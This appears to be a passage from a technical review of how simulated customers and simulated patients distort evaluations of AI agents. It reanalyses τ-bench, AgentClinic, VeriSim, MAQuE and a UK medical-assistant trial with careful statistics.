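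Before the study, the researchers removed names and personality cues from the instructions so that no participant had to act detail-oriented or answer to someone else's name. Participants were to stick to the facts in the instructions and otherwise talk as they normally would.

With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, and the outcome calibration error was 15.1 points. Two of the six bins stand out:

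| Bin | Simulated users | US participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0% | 30.8% | 30.8 |
| Fourth hardest | 60% | 39.0% | 21.0 |

For these two bins with equal weights, the error is

(|0 − 30.8| + |60 − 39.0|) / 2 = 51.8 / 2 = 25.9.

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users underestimate the agent on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones.

### Regression to the mean

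The simulated success rates in this comparison come from the same five runs that Seshadri and colleagues used to sort the tasks into bins, so the rates are exactly 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. The bin each task went into also depended partly on chance.

Suppose an agent has a 15% chance of succeeding at a task with a simulated user. It will fail all five runs 44% of the time (0.85^5), giving the task a measured success rate of 0%, even though the agent would sometimes succeed in new runs. Similarly, some tasks with five successes out of five were lucky. This is regression to the mean: results selected for being extreme tend to be less extreme the next time, even if nothing has changed.

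The size of the effect depends on how the tasks' true success rates are distributed. If they are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a task with k successes in five runs has an expected success rate of (k + 1)/7 in new runs:

| First five runs | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected in new runs | 14% | 29% | 43% | 57% | 71% | 86% |

The average gap between the two rows is 8.6 points. So even if people had the same chance of success as the simulated users, this method's expected error would be at least 8.6 points, more than half of the 15.1 that Seshadri and colleagues report.

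In the hardest bin, regression to the mean alone would raise the success rate from 0% to about 14%, and the observed 30.8% is about two standard errors above that. In the 60% bin, it would lower the rate only to about 57%, so it can't explain the observed 39.0%, which is about 1.7 standard errors lower. But each bin has only three tasks, and much of the gap in the 60% bin could be because its tasks happened to go well with the simulated user.

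There may also be a real effect in the hardest bin. In one of its tasks, a customer regrets buying a 500 ml water bottle and wants to change it to another recently ordered bottle that holds 1,000 ml. If GPT-4o always interprets an instruction like this in a way that leads to the wrong bottle, the agent will fail every time. People would interpret it in different ways, and some would end up with the right bottle.

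A simple remedy would be to sort the tasks using one set of runs and calculate the simulated success rates from another. In their rerun with a less polite user, Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks again using the new results, so they did not separate the two steps in this way.

The way tasks are sorted by difficulty seems to affect the results of the other study as well. Zhou and colleagues first reported a calibration error of 20.6 points for GPT-4o, then 9.6 in a revised version with fixed difficulty bins. MiniMax-M2.5's error rose from 8.8 to 18.8. The behavioural scores are identical in both versions, so the new bins probably caused these changes.

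### Inflated scores or errors in both directions?

Zhou and colleagues stress that simulated users inflate agents' measured success, while Seshadri and colleagues report both overestimates and underestimates. These findings are more compatible than they first appear.

If the six bins have equal weight, the absolute gaps in the second study total 6 × 15.1 = 90.6 points. The two bins above account for 51.8 of those points, which leaves 38.8 for the other four. The simulated success rates average exactly 50% because of how the tasks were chosen, and people's average is 45.2%, so the net overestimate summed over all six bins is 6 × 4.8 = 28.8 points. Without the same two bins, it is 28.8 + 30.8 − 21.0 = 38.6 points.

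The absolute and net totals for those four bins are almost the same, so the simulated success rate must have been too high or about right in each. It was clearly too low only in the hardest bin, where it was 0% and so could not have been too high.

The hardest bin also makes up a sixth of Seshadri and colleagues' sample by design. Its share of the full retail set is probably smaller, since GPT-4o succeeded 67.8% of the time there when it also simulated the user. An average over the whole benchmark, like Zhou and colleagues', would therefore give more weight to the tasks on which simulated users are too easy.

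The evidence for inflation is still much stronger in Zhou and colleagues' study. The smaller study's 4.8-point difference has a standard error of about 4 points, mostly because the study had only 18 tasks with five simulated runs each. The studies also used different agents, and neither can show whether GPT-5.2 gains more or less from an easy customer than GPT-4o does.

### Dialect, age and country

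The agent's success depended on who the participants were. Seshadri and colleagues recruited White participants in the United States who described their everyday English as mostly Standard American English, and Black participants who described theirs as mostly African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

| Age | Standard American English | AAVE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.2 |
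| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 |

After adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were still about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English as for AAVE speakers. This overall gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain that the gap widens with age, because only 22 AAVE speakers were 55 or over.

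It isn't clear what causes the gap. The two groups wrote turns of about the same length (12.6 and 12.4 words) and were polite about equally often. The agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging the correct item for the wrong replacement, in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% of the others. The agent may have misunderstood the AAVE speakers, but the two groups may also have read the instructions differently. Because the study recruited by race and dialect together, it can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

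The outcome calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Much of this difference follows from the groups' different success rates. Both groups are compared with the same simulated results, which average 50%, and the error can't be smaller than the gap between that average and the group's own. The gap is 0.6 points for Standard American English speakers and 10.6 for AAVE speakers.

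Differences between countries were smaller. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded 46.2% of the time in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, and no difference was statistically significant. Calibration errors ranged from 15.6 points in Kenya to 18.9 in India. Each group had about 40 people, which leaves only about 27 conversations per bin, so sampling noise alone would produce an error of around 7 points. The calibration errors are therefore too rough to show which country the simulated user represents best.

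Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated user a local first name and a home in Mumbai, Nairobi or Lagos, with mixed effects. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria. They re-sorted the tasks each time, which could account for some of these changes. They saw no obvious change in how the simulated user wrote.

### The limits of paid role-play

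Participants in both studies were playing customers, and none of them owned the air purifier. They could misread the script describing what the customer wanted, a mistake that real customers can't make about their own wishes.

Such mistakes were common. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was responsible:

| Customer played by | Agent's fault | Customer's fault | Fault of both | Another cause |
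|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simulated user | 48.9% | 40.0% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| A person | 24.5% | 62.2% | 11.1% | 2.2% |

By a rough calculation, if the same shares apply to all the failures with US participants, the user alone caused the failure in about 34% of all conversations. Leaving those conversations out would raise the agent's success rate with people from 45% to about 69%. The same calculation raises its success rate with simulated users from 50% to about 63%, so the agent would have done better with people. With only 45 failures of each kind, this reversal could easily be chance, but it means that the lower success rate with people doesn't necessarily show how the agent would do with real customers.

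Zhou and colleagues tried to remove bad role-play by having GPT-5 review each conversation and survey, and kept only those it passed. One author had labelled 51 conversations to check this filter. It passed 34 of the 40 labelled good and 2 of the other 11. If the filter tended to reject people who were vague or difficult, the remaining participants would be more cooperative than the original group, and the true gap between people and simulated users would be larger than measured.

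The chat window may also have helped the participants. It showed them some of the agent's reasoning and tool use, which τ-bench doesn't show to its simulated users.

Role-play also can't show when a customer would lose interest. A τ-bench instruction tells the simulated customer what to want. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) uses 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a match for their child. 793 of these customers paid. At several points in each of 374 conversations, Chen gave a Claude model the conversation so far and had it write the customer's next message. Another model rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4).

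The simulated customers showed more interest than the real ones, by 0.40 of a step for people who never paid and 0.09 of a step for people who did. When one real customer wrote "Busy", the simulated version asked about the price instead. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real customers and 75.2% of simulated ones seemed to be considering a purchase.

Even a perfect simulated user would show some difference between buyers and non-buyers, which Chen treats as the main failure. A real customer's next message contains some hint of whether they will eventually pay. The model has only the conversation so far, so at best it can write what a typical customer would say at that point. It will seem keener than a customer who is about to leave and less keen than one who is about to buy.

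The better evidence is that the simulated customers were keener than both real buyers and real non-buyers. If 28% of customers are buyers, as in the full data, the simulated customers were too keen by about 0.31 of a step on average. When Chen told the model that it could be uninterested or impatient, the difference changed to +0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers, an average of about +0.02. Chen considers this a failure because the gap between the groups remained, but the result is close to what an accurate simulated user would produce.

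Matchmaking sales are very different from returning an air purifier, because a customer making a return has already decided what to do. But real customers of a shop or an airline can also give up halfway, and the two τ-bench studies would not reveal whether a simulated user never gives up.

### One agent per study

Each of the two main studies tested only one agent with real people. They can therefore show that simulated users change that agent's score, but not whether simulated users would shift all agents' scores by about the same amount or change how the agents rank.

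Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and five user models, which ranked in nearly the same order on the User-Sim Index as before. But they had no human conversations with Gemini, so they compared its simulated customers with people who had talked to GPT-5.2. GPT-3.5 Turbo's calibration error fell to 10.5 points, but this means little because the error compares Gemini's success with simulated users to GPT-5.2's success with people.

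*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* had 36 people talk to two agents in 239 chats on τ²-bench tasks. The interface revealed the customer's details gradually, so participants couldn't recite them all at the start. The agents succeeded in 29.5% and 36.4% of chats. Both were versions of the same model trained on different conversations, so the study is more a second check on a single model than a ranking of agents.

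### What the reward misses

Errors in the task reward also affect comparisons between people and simulated users. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 315 of the 495 human conversations earned a reward of 1 and 180 earned 0. Participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those with a reward of 1. Their judgments therefore matched the reward only about half the time. The live study in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* found a similar mismatch, with participants judging the task complete in 56.0% and 62.6% of chats with the two agents, roughly twice the rates from the automatic check.

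Some of this disagreement arises because customers can't see the database and may not know the shop's policy, not because the reward is wrong. A customer who gets a refund that the policy forbids will be satisfied, but the reward should still be 0. In other tasks, the agent is supposed to refuse. When participants reported that the agent couldn't help because of a policy and had explained why, the reward was 1 in 81% of cases.

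The bigger problem for these comparisons is that τ-bench accepts only one final database. Suppose the instruction asks for the most expensive skateboard and a participant, after seeing the prices, settles for the second most expensive. The shop has served its customer well, but the reward is 0. A simulated user that follows the instruction exactly would earn a reward of 1 with the same agent. Some of the 14-point gap between people and the most favourable simulated user could therefore come from people being more flexible than the benchmark allows. Someone could find out how much by going through Zhou and colleagues' transcripts of the about 127 conversations that satisfied the participant but earned no reward, and separating the agent's mistakes from the customer's changes of mind.

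## Simulated patients in tests of diagnostic dialogue

Unlike a customer who wants to return an air purifier, a patient usually doesn't know what the problem is, so a doctor has to work it out from the patient's answers and from tests. Many medical exams for language models put the whole case in the question, so the model doesn't have to gather information. In interactive benchmarks, the agent plays a doctor who starts with a single complaint and must ask for everything else. The simulated user is a simulated patient, and the user model is called the patient model.

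### One case record, four roles

Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2024), in *AgentClinic*, took cases from the US medical licensing exam, had GPT-4 sort the details into fields, and checked the results by hand. One record describes a 45-year-old smoker with a blood clot in his lung. The benchmark splits it among four language models:

| Role | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Doctor agent | A task: diagnose a patient with chest pain and shortness of breath |
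| Simulated patient | His history, symptoms and habits, such as that the pain came on suddenly while he was walking his dog and eases when he sits |
| Source of test results | Vital signs, examination findings, blood tests and scans |
| Grader | The correct diagnosis, pulmonary embolism |

The doctor agent can ask 20 questions, and each test it orders counts as one of them. The simulated patient answers in one to three sentences and is instructed to describe symptoms only if asked and never to name the disease. When the doctor agent gives a diagnosis, the grader decides whether it means the same thing as the correct one, so "PE" counts as pulmonary embolism.

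The simulated patient controls only part of the evidence. In this case, the scan report states that there is a pulmonary embolism, so a doctor agent that orders the scan gets the diagnosis whatever the patient has said. But the model that supplies test results may return "Normal Readings" for any test missing from the record. If the doctor agent ordered a lung perfusion scan, another standard test for pulmonary embolism, it could get a normal result even though the patient has one.

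### Leaks and omissions

In AgentClinic, the patient model never receives the diagnosis. *MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) describes other benchmarks as less careful. Some give the doctor agent the first sentence of the case or a list of possible answers. Others give the patient model the correct diagnosis so that it can invent details the record lacks. These details are likely to be typical of the disease, which would make the case easier to diagnose than the real one.

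Sanghvi and colleagues collected 4,421 cases and removed any mention of the diagnosis. GPT-4o played the patient. It was given the rest of the case, including test results, and had to answer "I don't know" to anything the case didn't cover. A language model then judged all 84,739 replies that the simulated patient gave to their doctor agent.

The judge found errors in 2.8% of the replies. In 1,513 replies, the patient withheld information that was in the record, typically after a broad question. It made up a detail in 457 replies, contradicted the record in 368, and volunteered information in only 48. Simulated customers, by contrast, mostly erred by saying too much. The difference may arise because the patient was prompted to provide only what the doctor asked for.

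With an error rate of 2.8% per reply and an average of 19 replies per conversation, about 42% of conversations would contain at least one error if errors were independent (1 − 0.972^19).

### AgentClinic's change of patient

Schmidgall and colleagues also changed the patient model. The table shows how often the doctor agent reached the correct diagnosis.

| Patient model | GPT-4 as doctor | GPT-3.5 as doctor |
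|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | 48% | 37% |
| Mixtral | 46% | – |

One of the earliest experiments of this kind was too small to support the conclusion drawn from it, that the patient model is an important factor in an agent's score.

The benchmark now has 215 licensing-exam cases, but the experiment seems to use the first version, which had 107. Its 38% score for GPT-3.5 matches the main result in that version, while the current version gives 36.6%. With 107 cases, the standard error of the 52% score is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 107), or 4.8 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 6.8 points, so the drops of 4 and 6 points could easily be due to chance. Even with 215 cases, the standard error of a difference would be 4.8 points, and chance could still explain the drops.

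Comparing results case by case would be more sensitive, since every patient model played the same cases. The largest drop, from 52% to 46%, amounts to seven cases. It would be statistically significant if GPT-4 lost eight cases and gained one when the patient model changed (p = 0.04), but not if it lost nine and gained two (p = 0.07). Rerunning the same conversations would probably change more than eleven results.

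The interaction between doctor and patient is smaller still. Replacing the GPT-4 patient with GPT-3.5 cost the GPT-4 doctor 4 points and the GPT-3.5 doctor 1 point:

(52 − 48) − (38 − 37) = 3 points,

with a standard error of about 9.5. In the additive model, this makes each pairing's interaction effect only 0.75 points, up or down. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that a doctor agent may do better when the same model plays the patient. The average advantage of same-model pairings is

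λ = (52 + 37)/2 − (48 + 38)/2 = 1.5 points,

with a standard error of 4.8. Only the difference between the doctors clearly exceeds chance. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 12.5 points on average, about 2.6 standard errors.

The transcripts suggest how the choice of patient model might affect the score. GPT-3.5 was more likely to echo the doctor's question. Asked about muscle twitching or cramps, it answered that it hadn't experienced any muscle twitching or cramps. GPT-4, asked about recent infections, mentioned back-to-back colds and a stomach bug. Schmidgall and colleagues think such extra details may explain the higher score with a GPT-4 patient. But the GPT-3.5 patient had no symptom to report and the GPT-4 patient had several, so the two examples don't show that one model gives more detail than the other. Three raters with medical degrees also complained of wordy patients who repeated questions,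 and gave the simulated patients 6.7 out of 10 for realism.

Reducing the doctor agent's limit from 20 questions to 10 had a much larger effect, lowering GPT-4's accuracy from 52% to 25%. A simulated patient who wastes the doctor's questions could therefore lower accuracy substantially, especially under a tight limit.

### A stronger model as the patient

*Towards Next-Generation Medical Agent* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) replaced GPT-4 with o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in different AgentClinic roles. It used 120 licensing-exam cases and 120 harder ones from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

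| Roles played by o1-preview | Exam cases | Journal cases |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4 in all four) | 59.2% | 25.0% |
| Patient only | 58.3% | 23.3% |
| Doctor only | 77.5% | 38.3% |
| All four | 75.8% | 35.8% |

Using o1-preview only for the patient changed the number of correct diagnoses by one on the exam cases and two on the journal cases. Using it only for the doctor added 22 correct diagnoses on the exam cases and 16 on the journal cases. Xu and colleagues explain that the patient has a passive role, so better reasoning doesn't help it much. The o1-preview patient also increased the time per exam case from 90 to 208 seconds. The grader and the source of test results also change in the last row, so it can't be used to calculate an interaction between doctor and patient.

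This result is compatible with AgentClinic's, although it looks like the opposite. The o1-preview patient lowered accuracy by an average of 1.3 points across both sets of cases, with a standard error of about 4.2. The true effect could therefore be anything from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of 7, a range that includes differences as large as those in AgentClinic.

Both experiments show that the choice of doctor model mattered more than the choice of patient model, at least among these models, which are all now old. A simulated patient in this design also has fewer ways to affect the result than a simulated customer, because it can't accept a wrong booking, forget to reseat a SIM card or hang up before the agent has finished. If it answers a question badly, the doctor agent can often order a test instead.

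### Adding noise to the same patient

Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSim*, kept the patient model the same and changed how the patient communicates. They defined six kinds of communication noise: poor memory, limited health literacy, strong emotion, rambling, reluctance to discuss stigmatised subjects, and fixed beliefs about the diagnosis. Each has five levels, as in these two examples:

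| Level | Memory | Reluctance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives exact dates and times | Mentions alcohol, drugs and sexual history immediately |
| 1 | Can date events to within a day or two | Hesitates over very sensitive subjects |
| 2 | Is vague, as in "sometime last month" | Avoids embarrassing subjects or plays them down |
| 3 | Mixes up the order of events | Denies drinking or drug use until the doctor probes with empathy |
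| 4 | Can't put events in order | May lie to hide the truth |

A simulated patient instructed to be confused may also invent symptoms. To prevent this, the system breaks each reply into separate medical claims and looks up related terms in a medical database. A language model then compares the claims with the patient's record. If it finds an invented fact, the patient model generates a new reply, up to twice. If the last attempt also fails, the system substitutes a reply with no medical content. This cut the rate of invented facts from 24.2% to 6.7%. In a separate test on 200 labelled claims, the check caught 71 of 79 fabrications and wrongly rejected 5 true claims.

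The protection against leaking the diagnosis is less certain. Mansouri and colleagues write that the model generating the patient's replies never sees the diagnosis, but the prompt they print includes it in a line telling the patient not to use the term.

One study tested seven doctor agents on 300 cases, with Llama-3.1-70B simulating the patients. Each case had an ideal patient, with noise at level 0 throughout, and a noisy patient, with two kinds of noise at levels 1 to 3.

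| Doctor agent | Training | Ideal patient | Noisy patient | Change in accuracy | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | General | 84.5% | 69.2% | −15.3 | +34.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | General | 82.1% | 65.5% | −16.6 | +35.3% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Medical | 79.2% | 63.1% | −16.1 | +36.0% |
| Meditron-70B | Medical | 78.4% | 62.8% | −15.6 | +35.2% |
| BioMistral-7B | Medical | 64.2% | 41.8% | −22.4 | +50.0% |
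| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 61.8% | 40.2% | −21.6 | +48.8% |
| Mistral-7B | General | 58.0% | 33.5% | −24.5 | +55.1% |

Robustness to noise seems to depend more on model size than on medical training. The two large medical models lost about 16 points, as did the large general ones, while BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, lost 22.4. On average, the three small models lost 6.9 points more than the four large ones, a difference of about 2.4 standard errors if the results are independent.

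The noisy patient lowered every score and widened the gap between the best and worst agents from 26.5 to 35.7 points, an interaction effect, but the ranking of the seven agents did not change. The losses might have been larger with AgentClinic's limit of 20 questions, because VeriSim allows conversations of up to 40 turns, which gave its doctor agents room to ask more questions when the answers were unclear.

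### What controlled noise can isolate

Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the patient changes many things at once, including reply length, the amount of echoing, medical knowledge and how closely the model follows the prompt. If the doctor's accuracy falls, the comparison can't show which of these caused it. VeriSim keeps the patient model, the record and the fact check the same, so the added noise is the only deliberate change.

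Researchers can also add noise in steps. With Qwen-2.5-72B as the doctor, one kind of noise lowered the score by 9.7 points, two by 15.3 and three by 18.0. A drop that grows with the noise is better evidence of a cause than a single difference between two patient models. However, the main results combine different pairs of noise types, so they don't show which type lowers the score most.

How patients talk is also not fully separate from what they report. In one example, chest pain began three days ago, but the noisy patient says, "maybe last week? Or was it the week before?" This passes the fact check because the symptom is still chest pain. But when the pain began is also a medical fact, and a doctor might treat pain that started three days ago as more urgent. Reluctant patients withhold information, at least until the doctor asks in the right way. Raising two kinds of noise from level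 0 to level 3 also lowered the share of replies faithful to the record from 99.6% to 93.3%. Some of the loss in accuracy may therefore come from missing or wrong facts, not from the way patients express them.

Models also don't always follow instructions to behave in a certain way. When Schmidgall and colleagues told GPT-4 to act with a gender bias, it openly refused in 13 of 107 conversations. Mansouri and colleagues had a physician and a nurse rate how well the simulated patients showed their assigned noise, and each gave an average rating of about 4.1 out of 5.

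The loss of 15 points or more is measured against an ideal patient rather than an average one. The level 0 patient uses correct anatomical terms and remembers that the pain began on Tuesday at around 8 a.m., and few people talk like that. Mansouri and colleagues based the kinds of noise on medical research, but they didn't measure how often real patients reach each level. A trial at Oxford that put people in the patient's place gives more direct evidence about real conversations.

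### Rules for what the patient reveals

Other benchmarks control the patient's information more directly. In *The Dialogue That Heals*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) present MAQuE, which splits each record into single facts and lets the patient reveal at most three per reply. They added this limit and two other behaviours one after another, using GPT-4o-mini as both doctor and patient.

| Simulated patient | Correct diagnoses | Share of facts obtained |
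|---|---|---|
| Basic | 57.6% | 51.3% |
| With at most three facts per reply | 56.8% | 43.8% |
| With vague, everyday language as well | 52.0% | 39.7% |
| With memory lapses and emotion as well | 51.4% | 39.5% |

The limit reduced the facts obtained by 7.5 points, but correct diagnoses by only 0.8. This fits the finding from *UserProxyBench* that premature disclosure hardly changed the task reward. A doctor agent can often make a diagnosis without most of the record. In MAQuE's main experiment, each agent asked the questions and GPT-5 made the diagnosis from the transcript. GPT-5 was right 40.4% of the time when it knew only the main complaint and 85.2% with the full record. GPT-4o's questions obtained 37.4% of the facts, and GPT-5 was right 69.2% of the time with those transcripts.

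Vague language seems to have lowered the scores more than the limit did. But the scores are all multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests that Gong and colleagues used 500 cases. The standard error of a difference would then be about 3 points, and only the total fall of 6.2 points is about twice that. The total fall is also much smaller than the falls in VeriSim, perhaps partly because MAQuE's basic patient is an ordinary simulated patient instead of an ideal one.

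Limiting both the number of facts per reply and the number of rounds can prevent a doctor agent from learning everything about a case. MAQuE allows ten rounds and three facts per reply, so the patient can reveal at most 30 facts. Its licensing-exam cases contain 36 on average, so even a perfect doctor agent couldn't obtain every fact in a typical case.

Liao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator*, made disclosure depend on the kind of question. Their simulator, SAPS, has three parts. A state tracker sorts the doctor's latest message into one of ten types, a memory bank retrieves the relevant part of the record, and a response generator writes the reply. These are some of the rules:

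| What the doctor does | What the patient should do |
|---|---|
| Asks about something in the record | Give that information |
| Asks about something not in the record | Deny it |
| Asks a vague or very broad question | Ask the doctor to be more specific |
| Recommends a test that is in the record | Give the result |
| Changes the subject | Return to the consultation |

This restores some of the structure of older agenda-based simulators, in which explicit rules determined what the user revealed. It also gives Liao and colleagues specific behavior to test. They wrote 4,000 test questions based on 50 hospital cases and measured, among other things, whether the patient said more than the doctor had asked for or revealed information after a question that shouldn't have produced any.

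The patients in the two designs would respond differently to the same question. Suppose an agent asks the man with the lung clot how he has been feeling. MAQuE's patient could mention the chest pain, the breathlessness and the relief when he sits. If the state tracker classified the question as too broad, SAPS's patient would ask what exactly the agent wants to know. An agent that tends to ask broad questions would therefore do relatively better in MAQuE, even if the same model played the patient in both.

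SAPS also depends on how strictly the state tracker matches a request to the record. In a conversation that Liao and colleagues print, the doctor agent recommends an ear examination and a CT scan, and the patient replies with the findings of an MRI scan, so the doctor agent gets useful evidence from a test it didn't name.

The benchmarks differ in how the simulated patient answers when the record lacks a detail. If the doctor agent asks about fever and the record doesn't mention it, SAPS's patient denies having one, while Sanghvi and colleagues' patient says, "I don't know." The agent can use the denial to rule out an infection, perhaps wrongly, but "I don't know" gives it no information about fever.

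### A patient who often doesn't know

Sanghvi and colleagues' simulated patient said it didn't know in 57% to 69% of rounds, depending on the design of the doctor agent. With their full system, which combines several models to ask questions and weigh diagnoses, it did so in 58% of rounds, giving about 11 such answers per conversation and only 8 informative ones.

The full system was right in 57.4% of cases, compared with 66.8% for GPT-4o when given the whole case at once. Sanghvi and colleagues suggest three reasons for the 9.4-point gap: language models do worse when information arrives over several turns, the patient often doesn't know the answer to a question, and GPT-4o may have seen some of the cases during training. They don't measure how much each contributes.

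When the patient correctly answers "I don't know," the detail is also missing from the full case, so GPT-4o could not have read it there either. The doctor still wastes a question, which matters because 89% of conversations used all 20 turns. A patient who withholds a recorded detail deprives the doctor of evidence, but this happened only about once in every three conversations.

Sanghvi and colleagues also compared 15 versions of the doctor agent and found a correlation of −0.79 between accuracy and the share of "I don't know" answers. Almost all of this correlation comes from one version, which began trying to distinguish between specific diagnoses on the second turn. It diagnosed only 34.7% of cases correctly, and the patient answered "I don't know" in 68.7% of rounds. Without that version, the correlation is −0.25. All the versions questioned the same simulated patient, so the differences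 come from the doctors' questions. An agent that settles too early on the wrong disease will probably ask about details that are irrelevant to the patient's actual disease and therefore missing from the record.

The accuracy gap between dialogue and full information also varies greatly with the source of the cases. It was 25.4 points on published case reports from PubMed, where GPT-4o got 92.0% right with the full case and may have memorized some of the answers. On the other four sets of cases, the gap averaged 5.4 points, and on one of them the system did slightly better in dialogue than GPT-4o did with the full case. Uninformative replies therefore probably lowered this system's accuracy by about 5 points at most, and the general difficulty of long conversations may account for some of that drop.

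## Simulated patients compared with real people

In AgentClinic, the agent plays the doctor and makes the diagnosis. People who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms have to decide what to do themselves, so correct advice helps only if they recognise and follow it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with 1,298 UK adults, then repeated the experiment with a language model in place of the participants.

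### Ten scenarios and three assistants

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario includes irrelevant details, such as what the student is studying, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

For each scenario, participants chose which service the patient needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their decision. The three doctors had agreed unanimously on the best service. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one from a list that four other doctors had drawn up.

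Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group consulted GPT-4o, one consulted Llama 3, and one consulted Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

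| Who answered | Right service | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 64.7% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 48.8% | 99.2% |
| Command R+ alone | 55.5% | 90.8% |
| People with any of the three | under 44.2% | under 34.5% |

People with an assistant did no better than the control group at choosing a service, and they did worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

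### Where the right answer got lost

The assistants named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one only 66% to 73% of the time, probably because participants hadn't given them enough information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants gave only part of the relevant information in their first message, and only 7 of those 16 added more symptoms later.

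Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as an example of inconsistent advice, but only the second participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a typical sign of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o should arguably have asked the first participant about it. An evaluation couldn't test whether the assistant asks if the simulated patient copied "suddenly" from its instructions every time.

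Even when an assistant mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their answer. The assistants suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were relevant, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the right ones. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition more often than the other two assistants, yet its users listed the fewest.

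### The same trial with simulated participants

In the simulated version, GPT-4o played every participant, whichever assistant it was consulting. Bean and colleagues adapted the prompt from an earlier medical benchmark, telling GPT-4o that it was a patient with no medical knowledge and that it should use everyday language, keep its messages fairly short and not invent symptoms. The simulated participant talked to the assistant until it was ready to answer the two questions. They ran ten conversations for each combination of scenario and assistant, 300 in total.

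The simulated participants chose the right service 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real people. The assistants alone chose the right service 56.3% of the time on average, so going through a simulated patient does not seem to have reduced accuracy on that task. The assistants alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. The simulated participants scored 34 points lower than that and real people at least 60 points lower, so the simulation reproduced only about half of the drop.

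Replacing the people who used assistants with simulated participants could have reversed the trial's conclusion. The simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, while the odds ratio implies that the control group did so at most about 48% of the time. Researchers comparing the two would have concluded that assistants help people recognise what is wrong with them, which is the opposite of what the trial found.

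The simulated participants also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, either all ten chose the right service or all ten chose a wrong one. If every conversation had a 57.3% chance of success, ten identical results would occur only 0.4% of the time (0.573^10 + 0.427^10). Some scenarios are easier than others, which makes identical results more likely, but real people's results for a scenario were much more mixed.

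This would make an assistant look far more consistent than it is. Of the 30 combinations, 26 either succeeded every time or failed every time. With 172 successes in 300 conversations, between 14 and 16 combinations must have succeeded all ten times. The pass^10 score would therefore be 47% to 53%, not far below the average success rate of 57%. Because repeated conversations mostly had the same result, all 300 give little more information about how simulated participants would do on new scenarios than 30 would have.

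### Weak slopes and flat ones

A simulator that overestimates success could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find hard. To check this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line for each assistant across the ten scenarios:

people's accuracy = a + b × simulated accuracy.

If the simulation predicted people's results perfectly, the slope b would be 1 and a would be 0. If it had no linear relationship to them, b would be 0. These are the estimated slopes with their 95% margins of error:

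| Assistant | Choice of service | Relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The slopes for the choice of service are hard to interpret because nearly all the simulated accuracies are 0% or 100%. The slope b is then roughly people's average accuracy on the scenarios that the simulated participants got right, minus people's average accuracy on the rest. For example, if people's accuracy on the ten scenarios ran from 20% to 65% in steps of five percentage points, and the simulated participants got exactly the five easiest right, people would average 55% on those five and 30% on the others. b would be only 0.25, even though the simulation had perfectly separated the easier scenarios from the harder ones.

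A slope of about 0.3 therefore shows that the simulation greatly exaggerates differences between scenarios, but not that it ranks them wrongly. A rank correlation would have been a better test of the ranking, although ties among the simulated scores would limit it too.

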